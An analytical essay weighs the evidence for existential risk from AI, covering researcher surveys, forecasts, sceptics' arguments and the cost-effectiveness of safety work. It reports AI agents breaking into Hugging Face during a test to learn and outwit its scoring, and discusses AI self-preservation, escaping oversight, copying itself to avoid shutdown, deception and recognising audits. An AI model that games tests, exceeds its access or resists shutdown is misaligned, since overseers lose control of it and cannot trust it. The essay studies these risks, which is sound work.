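AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest round, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to nearly 20,000 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

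One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 round. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. According to Hanania, the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent without much change in opinion.

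Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. The median audience member at a Harvard event on the subject put the probability at around 50 percent before the discussion began. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. That makes a large distortion less likely, but nobody knows how worried the non-responders were. In the 2024 round, about 760 people gave a figure of at least 10 percent. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, then about 4 percent of the people invited put the probability at 10 percent or more.

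The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance on the extinction question ranged from 38 to 51 percent across its versions. The effect is much larger on other subjects. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give even odds to the automation of every occupation until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question.

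The survey is therefore good evidence that many people who publish AI research take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting the next 75 years.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute puts more precisely defined questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. It includes the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses:

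| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who gave the two scenarios equal odds and accepted the medians would arrive at 6 percent by 2100. This figure can't be used to check the 10 percent from AI Impacts' survey, because the two are for different events. The forecasters' event would include a plague that killed a billion people, which would not be an existential catastrophe, and leave out a loss of control that killed no one, which would be.

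The institute scores its panel's forecasts as events unfold, so these figures are better supported than most. But it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast about 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament differed about tenfold on the existential risk from AI.

Expert panels can also give very different impressions of how likely similar events are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, collected over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would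 be 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a one in four chance, by 2031, to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The two results are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap heavily. Otherwise, experts who go through a long list of dangers one at a time may be overrating each one.

### What AI systems have done

The survey, the forecasts and Carlsmith's probabilities are all opinions, but the behaviour of AI systems is a different kind of evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí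 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators concluded the agents did so mainly to find out how the test would score them and then outwit it.

These incidents strongly support the limited conclusion that AI agents can pursue a goal by means that nobody intended, coordinate with each other, and get past their developers' controls before anyone notices. In 2021 Carlsmith could support his premises about unintended power-seeking with little more than reasoning, but now there are relevant incidents to observe.

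But breaking into one company falls far short of causing $1 trillion in damage, and even further short of taking permanent control over humanity. A sceptic can also take some comfort from the case, since people discovered the break-in, investigated it and told the public. The incidents deserve a higher cap than any of the opinions, but they are relevant to only part of the claim.

### The sceptics under the same cap

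People have predicted the end of the world many times. The preacher William Miller expected it by 1844, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Such predictions have a terrible record, and people can see this without understanding AI.

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century gives a rough way to turn that record into a probability. If something has not happened in n trials, and one had no idea beforehand how often it would, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1 / (n + 2). The next prediction of doom would then have about a 1 percent chance of coming true after 100 failed ones, and about a one in 10,000 chance after 10,000. The answer depends on which predictions are counted, and Miller's, which came from his reading of the Book of Daniel, has little in common with an argument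 about software.

The failure of every prediction of human extinction is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some of those came true. Others are hard to score, such as the prediction that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Computers mostly kept working, but programmers had spent years fixing the date error. The record of past predictions is a good reason to be sceptical of a new alarm, but not to put its probability near zero.

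*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines three other arguments that critics often make in the media. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so the team is not neutral.

One argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this, but even if it were true, it would have no bearing on the probability of extinction, because a danger can be both distracting and real. Another argument is that AI's dangers come from human carelessness and malice, so people should work on those failings instead. This doesn't lower the probability either, unless someone expects people to become much less careless.

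The third argument, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, does bear on the probability. Pinker, for example, advises anyone who fears a malevolent, all-powerful computer, "don't build one". Others point out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that people could switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent AI could earn money, manipulate people, break into secure networks and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. But they define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, so much of their reply follows from the definition. The definition leaves open whether anyone will build such a system soon. A cap should also apply to their reply as well as to the argument it answers.

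The arguments for AI risk are stronger when they doubt that developers would choose not to build a dangerous system. Developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and then all agree to hold back, even though a rival could profit by going ahead. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company paused.

A related view is that institutions will determine how quickly AI has its effects. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and governments may step in before the worst happens. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments can move quickly, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but it acted only after the company had released them.

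Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to change most workplaces gradually. It protects less against an accident inside an AI company, because a developer can lose control of a system that no customer has used. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents did not depend on businesses adopting those agents.

Critics also doubt that intelligence is enough to defeat humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, explains that designing a deadly virus is only a start. The maker has to get the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and one misplaced part can ruin the virus. Like Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't lead to omniscience, this makes particular scenarios less likely. The objection is weaker against a gradual loss of control in which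 people build the factories and laboratories themselves.

The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Carlsmith partly anticipated this objection. He chose 2070 as his end date, which is still decades away, so that he and many of his readers would live to see his premises confirmed or refuted.

### Two camps of experts

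Expert opinion suggests that people tend to accept or reject these arguments together, so a reader can't simply add them up as if they were independent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those invited, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

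The least worried experts also knew the least about the theory of AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts.

Ignorance may explain some of the scepticism, but causation could also run the other way. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to read about the danger, just as believers in astrology know more about it than people who think it is nonsense. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that hosted Field.

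The survey does help answer a different question, whether researchers worry only because they have absorbed the theory. Among academics, 70 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Yet on average they rated their agreement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks close to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their concern must have come from somewhere else, though possibly just from the news.

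### Counting arguments that share a source

The earlier formula for n arguments with a correlation of r, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), shows how much such overlap can cost. It comes from the way averaging reduces error. If s² is the variance of one estimate's error (the square of its standard deviation), the variance of the average of n estimates is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If n estimates each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent estimates has variance s² / m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of arguments, m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten arguments with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent arguments.

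Surveys are much less informative when respondents' errors are correlated. If the errors of the 1,580 researchers had a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because they read the same papers and news, their answers would count as about 20 independent opinions. The 0.05 is only an example, since nobody can measure the errors until the outcome is known.

In an extreme case from November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist in Jena, put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while 90 percent of human researchers in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 percent. Treating the models as independent would give an average of 10.2 percent with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But the models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned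 surveys, experts or forecasters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 241 models provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. Anyone who has already counted the surveys can ignore the models' answers.

Cotton-Barratt's warning about near-copies of a model applies here too. If someone has two models, A and B, adding a slight variation on A gives A's approach two votes out of three. One of the solutions he offered in the comments on the GiveWell post was to split the credence in A between the two versions so that they share one vote.

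Carlsmith's argument therefore shouldn't count separately from the similar arguments by Bostrom and others that he cites. He presents it as one version of a core argument that had long motivated concern about AI risk. The same applies to the sceptics' arguments "don't build one", "it needs our electricity" and "switch it off", which all assume that people will recognise the danger in time and act on it.

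Theory, surveys and forecasts also share some origins. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a long debate about the danger of superintelligence between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The debate is good evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. It also shows that some of today's most prominent advocates were already exchanging ideas in the same small circle then.

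Others later reached similar conclusions from a different background. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began warning the public in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and because the three have nearly the same expertise, a two-to-one majority doesn't settle the question.

The incidents of 2026 overlap least with the rest. AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed in June, before OpenAI's July disclosure, so neither survey's respondents could have been reacting to it. The incidents still overlap somewhat with the theory, because people who know it are quicker to see an agent's misbehaviour as a step towards catastrophe.

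A person can also count the same reason twice by taking a forecaster's low figure and lowering it further because governments will step in. As a reader of Hanania's article pointed out, some forecasters probably give low figures because they already expect governments to restrict AI.

### A ledger with illustrative weights

The table gives each line of argument points, up to a limit that depends on how robust the argument is and how directly it bears on the claim of a serious risk. The weights are illustrative, and another reader could defend different ones.

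| Line of argument | For | Against | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step argument | 2 | | Clear, but the probabilities are personal judgments |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2 | | Large sample, few replies, sensitive to wording |
| Forecasts | 2 | | Precise questions, but no way yet to score the long-range answers |
| Behaviour of AI systems | 3 | | Well documented, but the harm so far is small |
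| Failed predictions of disaster | | 2 | Long record, loose comparison |
| People will refuse to build it or will switch it off | | 1 | Depends on spotting the danger and cooperating |
| Institutions will react in time | | 1 | True of many technologies, less so of accidents inside AI companies |
| Physical obstacles and limits of intelligence | | 1 | Rules out some scenarios, not all |

Simple addition gives 9 points for and 5 against, which overstates both sides. Suppose that the step-by-step argument, the surveys and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5. They then count as one and a half independent lines of evidence instead of three, and their 6 points fall to 3. If the two arguments that people or institutions will step in have the same correlation, their 2 points fall to 1.3. The totals are then 6 points for and 4.3 against.

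| Change to the ledger | For | Against | Serious risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Remove the argument, the surveys or the forecasts | 5.7 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Remove any two of these three | 5.0 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Remove all three | 3.0 | 4.3 | No |
| Remove the behaviour of AI systems | 3.0 | 4.3 | No |
| Treat correlated lines as exact duplicates | 5.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Double the weight of failed predictions | 6.0 | 6.3 | No |

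The case does not depend on any single opinion or theory. A reader who thinks Carlsmith's premises are worthless can discard them and still reach the same conclusion. The same is true of a reader who distrusts surveys and discards those, or one who cares only about existential catastrophes and discards the forecasts, which concern a smaller disaster.

The behaviour of AI systems matters more because it is the line of evidence least likely to share an error with the others. The verdict holds if that evidence is worth 2 points instead of 3, but not if it is worth 1. A critic who thinks a break-in at one company reveals almost nothing about the fate of humanity can therefore reasonably reject the claim. So can a critic who gives the record of failed predictions twice the weight it has in the table.

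The margin disappears if the claim is that the risk is at least 10 percent. Survey respondents are evenly split on that claim, the forecasters reach that figure only for a smaller disaster after rapid progress, and the incidents don't show whether the risk is 10 percent or 1 percent. Only Carlsmith's revised estimate clearly supports the higher figure, and the cap is meant to stop a single estimate from deciding the matter. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times. He may be right, but the capped arguments don't establish a risk that high.

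### Tiny probabilities and guesswork

Sceptics' arguments give little support to form (a) of the Pascalian charge, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. A critic can make a respectable case that the risk is half a percent, but comparing it to the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion requires an argument strong enough to rule out nearly every route to catastrophe, and the cap limits the weight of that argument too.

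Form (c) of the charge, that the probabilities are guesses, is harder to answer. The ledger replaces guessed probabilities with guessed weights. This is an improvement, because no single guess can move the total far and anyone can see which guesses change the verdict, but the weights are still guesses. Critics are also right to distrust the popularity of the 10 percent figure, since some of the people and most of the language models that give it have probably seen it elsewhere.

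The incidents are the exception, because investigators can examine what the agents did. They can also run new tests of how AI systems behave when given a chance to escape oversight, and the results could either strengthen or weaken the evidence of danger. Such tests would do more to answer form (c) than another survey of researchers, even a large one.

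## What AI risk work is worth without astronomical stakes

Even strong evidence of a 1 percent risk doesn't show that a particular grant or career is worthwhile, because the work might not lower the risk. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people at stake multiplied by the reduction in their chance of dying. When many people contribute to that reduction, each is responsible for only part of it.

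Bostrom's argument from 10^52 lives depends almost entirely on the number of people at stake, which is so large that reducing the risk by even 10^-20 would be enough to justify the work. Counting only people alive today limits that number to about 8.2 billion, which advocates can't inflate.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, made a calculation of this kind in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they save over eight million lives in expectation. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. If he means 0.1 percent of the existing risk, and that risk is 10 percent, the figure is 820,000.

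Either would be a remarkable achievement for a small group of mathematicians. But Gowers only supposes the reduction, and he reports that Tsimerman himself thinks a treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more.

### What an economy should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should spend on AI safety if it cares only about people already alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount to give up.

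His model contains a single danger, which either kills everyone at the end of a decade or passes. If nobody spends anything, the probability is 1 percent. Money can remove at most half of that, with diminishing returns. One year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. If the country spends z years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

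0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^z

On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the calculation also includes the welfare of one future generation the size of the present one.

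Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high when checked against the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes a third of a percentage point of risk. After allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older, Jones values removing a whole point at 1.2 years of GDP. Removing a third of a point is then worth 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of the cost. The cause seems to be the length of the model's period. Ten years of spending lower the risk, but the equation includes only one year's lost consumption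 as the cost.

If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety (0.69 × 0.5% × 120, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 120 is the value of a life in years of GDP per head). On Jones's main assumptions, the country should therefore spend nothing. With the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar is worth spending if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 and 10 percent, depending on the survey and the wording. At 5 percent, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety, and at 10 percent, about $4.

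The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the size of the risk, but there is much less evidence about it. Economists can estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, but nobody has data on how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones treats every share from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, which implies only about a 1 percent chance that spending that much would remove less than a hundredth of the removable risk. The range has no negative values, so safety work does not increase the risk in any of the 10 million runs.

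In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't give the exact figure but that it was far above current spending. He may well be right, but only if the risk is higher or the work is more effective than his main case assumes.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a risk of about 1 percent, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. They conclude that the world is vastly underinvesting in AI safety. However, their calculation assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, so it gives the value of complete safety, which no existing safety work offers.

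### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, have a political reason for leaving out the distant future. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept it. Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety. They test a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters:

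1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
3. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
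5. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes the test. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if future generations aren't counted. Several inputs are deliberately cautious. With a central value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The benefits also exclude the lives of foreigners, whom the package would protect too.

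The 0.1 points in step 2 are a guess. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call "a low bar". But a small estimate can still be poorly supported, as was the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal offered the mugger. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so if the true effect is half of what they assume, it costs more than it is worth on their cautious figures.

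The result is also weak evidence about the value of AI work alone, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, while measures against pandemics take up more than 90 percent of the itemised costs. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate whether it would.

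### What a billion dollars buys

Other estimates that count only living people choose the effect of the work just as freely. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction from all causes over a century, and that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. The average cost came to $9,200 per year of life saved. Lewis considers this better value than extra health spending in rich countries, but worse than the best health programmes in poor countries.

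Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people can ignore very small probabilities and still give priority to the distant future. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Kosonen estimates that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. This assumes that the risk over the next century is 0.1 percent and that the money removes a hundredth of it. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* is far more optimistic, putting the cost of saving a living person through AI risk work at $375, against $4,500 for global health work such as distributing bednets.

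The table converts these assumptions to a common scale, with 8.2 billion lives at stake.

| Source | Risk covered | Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | AI | 1 in 9 million | $1.1 million |
| Lewis | All causes of extinction | 1 in 1 million | $120,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | AI, nuclear war, pandemics | 1 in 400,000 | $49,000 |
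| Kosonen | AI | 1 in 100,000 | $12,000 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks* | AI | 1 in 3,000 | $375 |

The highest cost per life in the table is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the writers' different assumptions about how much risk money can remove, though the estimates also cover different risks and some are deliberately cautious. At the highest cost, AI risk work is a poor use of a donor's money, while at the lowest it is 12 times as cost-effective as bednets.

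This range is uncomfortable for supporters of AI risk work, but it is very different from the mugger's. With the stake fixed at 8.2 billion lives, supporters can make the work look better only by arguing that it reduces the risk by more, and a critic can ask for evidence of that. Counting only living people therefore answers form (d) of the Pascalian charge, that an enormous stake outweighs everything else. A bound on value would also limit the stake, but someone would have to decide where to set the bound.

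### God's coin

Form (b) of the charge is that one person's chance of changing the outcome is tiny, whatever the risk. Thornley addressed it in April 2026 with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for his victim's wallet. The victim thinks there is one chance in a bajillion that the stranger can do this, but the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the victim says that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

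That reply is no reason to hand over a wallet. The coin makes hell likely, but paying the stranger almost certainly has no effect on it. People make the same mistake when they answer the Pascalian charge by saying that their p(doom), their probability of an AI catastrophe, is 10 or 50 percent. The critic asked how much their work changes that probability.

Thornley still thinks one person's chance of making a difference is large enough, because the outcome is undecided and nearly everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Anyone can therefore indirectly influence the people who make a difference.

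This is a weak argument, because knowing someone doesn't mean you can influence them. If one attempt in ten succeeds at each of four links, a message gets through once in 10,000 tries, and if one in a hundred succeeds, it gets through once in 100 million. People who want AI companies to go faster can also pass messages through their acquaintances. Thornley is right that the chance is far better than one in a bajillion, but we can't work out how much better from the number of links.

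### One in a million

Even a very small chance can be worth acting on. Gregory Lewis points out that people routinely guard against risks of about one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Skipping one briefing would almost certainly make no difference, but passengers would be right to object. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance of a collision is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

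A common estimate of the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election is between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. With 50 million voters, that is between one in 50 million and one in 5 million. If a win for the better party is worth $100 to each of 50 million people, a vote for it is worth between $100 and $1,000 in expectation. The value would be about the same in a bigger country, because the chance of deciding the election would be smaller but the result would affect more people.

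These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can matter, but not that anyone has good grounds for using that figure for AI. Airlines have crash records and astronomers have measured orbits, so a cap lets their probabilities count in full, like Karnofsky's reliable 10/N chance. It would give far less weight to a made-up figure of one in a million.

AI safety work can also take up a whole career, while voting takes an hour. A person might accept long odds for an hour's effort and reasonably refuse them for 40 years of work, particularly if other careers offer a near-certain way to help.

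### Sharing one percentage point

Suppose that 20,000 people work on AI risk and together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Each worker's equal share of that reduction is 5 in 10 million. With 8.2 billion people at stake, each worker saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. If employing each worker costs $250,000 a year for ten years, that is about $600 per life, well below the $4,500 per life for bednets.

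The real field is smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, and a reader calculated from its past revisions that the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher. If 1,100 people achieved the same percentage point, each would account for about 75,000 lives, though a field that small might achieve much less.

Dividing the total equally also gives only the average effect per worker, but someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more worker would add. If the total effect grows with the square root of the number of workers, the next person adds half the average, or about 2,050 lives. If the field mainly lacks money or good ideas, another worker might add almost nothing.

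People who ignore any chance below one in a million would also ignore a chance of 5 in 10 million. Kosonen shows what is wrong with this through an example in which an asteroid is about to hit Earth. Humanity has many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work, but launching all of them would almost certainly stop the asteroid. If everyone refuses to launch a defence because it probably won't make a difference, everyone dies. Kosonen suggests that people should sometimes consider what they can achieve together.

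A commenter on the *Summary* objected that a utilitarian compares only the options open to them, and one person can't choose what the whole group does. This is a problem for people who round small probabilities down to zero, but not for people who use a cap, because a small share of a joint effect still counts in full if there is good evidence for that effect. But there isn't good evidence for the one percentage point in the example, and every figure derived from it is no more reliable than that assumption.

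### How little anyone has measured

Nobody has observed a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure how models behave in tests, and campaigners can count the laws they helped to pass, but inferring a change in the risk from either takes a further argument.

Elaborate models don't remove this problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, particularly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. Either reduction would justify almost any expense. But Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers every later danger, and describes the results as a scenario built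 from judgments about risk, not as estimated probabilities.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its view as a set of intuitions, reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The improvement is some evidence that technical work achieves something. It doesn't show how much worse the models would have been without safety specialists, because companies also want products that follow instructions and would have done some of the same work anyway.

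### Work that may raise the risk

The work could even do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way how. Developers care less about extinction than they should, but they still refuse to release a system that looks too dangerous. Safety research might reduce the danger to just below the level they accept, so they release a system they would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a company will accept a 10 percent risk, and its new system carries a risk of 12 percent. Safety work lowers that to 9 percent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the work removes three percentage points of risk. If it would have waited until the system was safe, the work adds nine. The work does more harm than good if there was more than a 25 percent chance that the company would have waited. A reader who thinks competition would force the release anyway therefore has less reason to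 worry about this kind of backfire.

Governments may behave in the same way. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses technology races between states, finds that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages their use. The extra use can cancel some of the safety benefit or reverse it. The finding applies less to a race in which rivals already use whatever they can build.

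Safety research can also help companies build more capable models, so Gan tests cases where it does. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that the research is not certain to help without much more campaigning. A reader replied that research at least exposes specific dangers, which campaigners need to know about. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more generally that no technical field is certain to help humanity, because the effect depends on who uses the results and how.

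Doubt about whether the work lowers or raises the risk can greatly reduce its expected value, or make it negative. Suppose the 20,000 hypothetical workers will either lower the risk by one point or raise it by one point. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of lowering it, the expected reduction is 0.02 points. Each worker then saves 82 lives in expectation instead of 4,100, and the cost per life saved rises from about $600 to about $30,000. At odds of 49 to 51, each worker causes 82 deaths in expectation. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds are probably worse than 51 to 49 but still considers AI safety a great cause.

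The collection *Quotes* goes further and expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the benefits against the possible harms precisely enough to say which are larger without making an arbitrary choice. That may be true of AI safety as a whole, but the evidence and the ways work can backfire differ from project to project, so donors and workers still have a basis for choosing between projects. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because companies will keep building more capable systems whether or not anyone studies their dangers.

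### Better and worse evidence

A cap on the weight of each argument favours work whose effects depend on fewer guesses:

| Kind of work | What people can measure | What they still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against pandemics | Frequency and cost of past pandemics | Success against a virus designed with AI |
| Training that makes models less deceptive | Behaviour in new tests and in larger models | Whether it lasts in far more capable systems |
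| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Whether the tests find it | Whether developers act on the results |
| Mathematical theory of AI safety | Whether the proofs are correct | Whether anyone uses the theory in time |
| Campaigns to slow AI down | Whether a law or treaty passes | Its effect on the risk, and the cost of delay |

Pandemic defences have the strongest case, because they are useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the annual chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States, which is more than their proposed measures cost. Their calculation doesn't rely on any estimate of extinction risk. Defences such as vaccines and protective equipment might also help against a virus that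 someone designs with AI, but they would do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control.

Training methods are the best-measured work aimed at AI systems themselves. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also made the model safer in a separate audit that used long conversations, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These results deserve more weight than a score on a single test, because the method worked in conditions it wasn't developed for. A system capable of overpowering humanity would be a much bigger change, and it might recognise that it was being audited.

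Tests for dangerous behaviour can be useful sooner than theory, because a developer or regulator can respond to a result straight away. But a system that passes may look safer than it is, which could encourage the kind of release that critics of safety work fear. In theoretical work, mathematicians can check a proof with great confidence, but the proof lowers the risk only if its assumptions fit real systems and somebody builds those systems accordingly.

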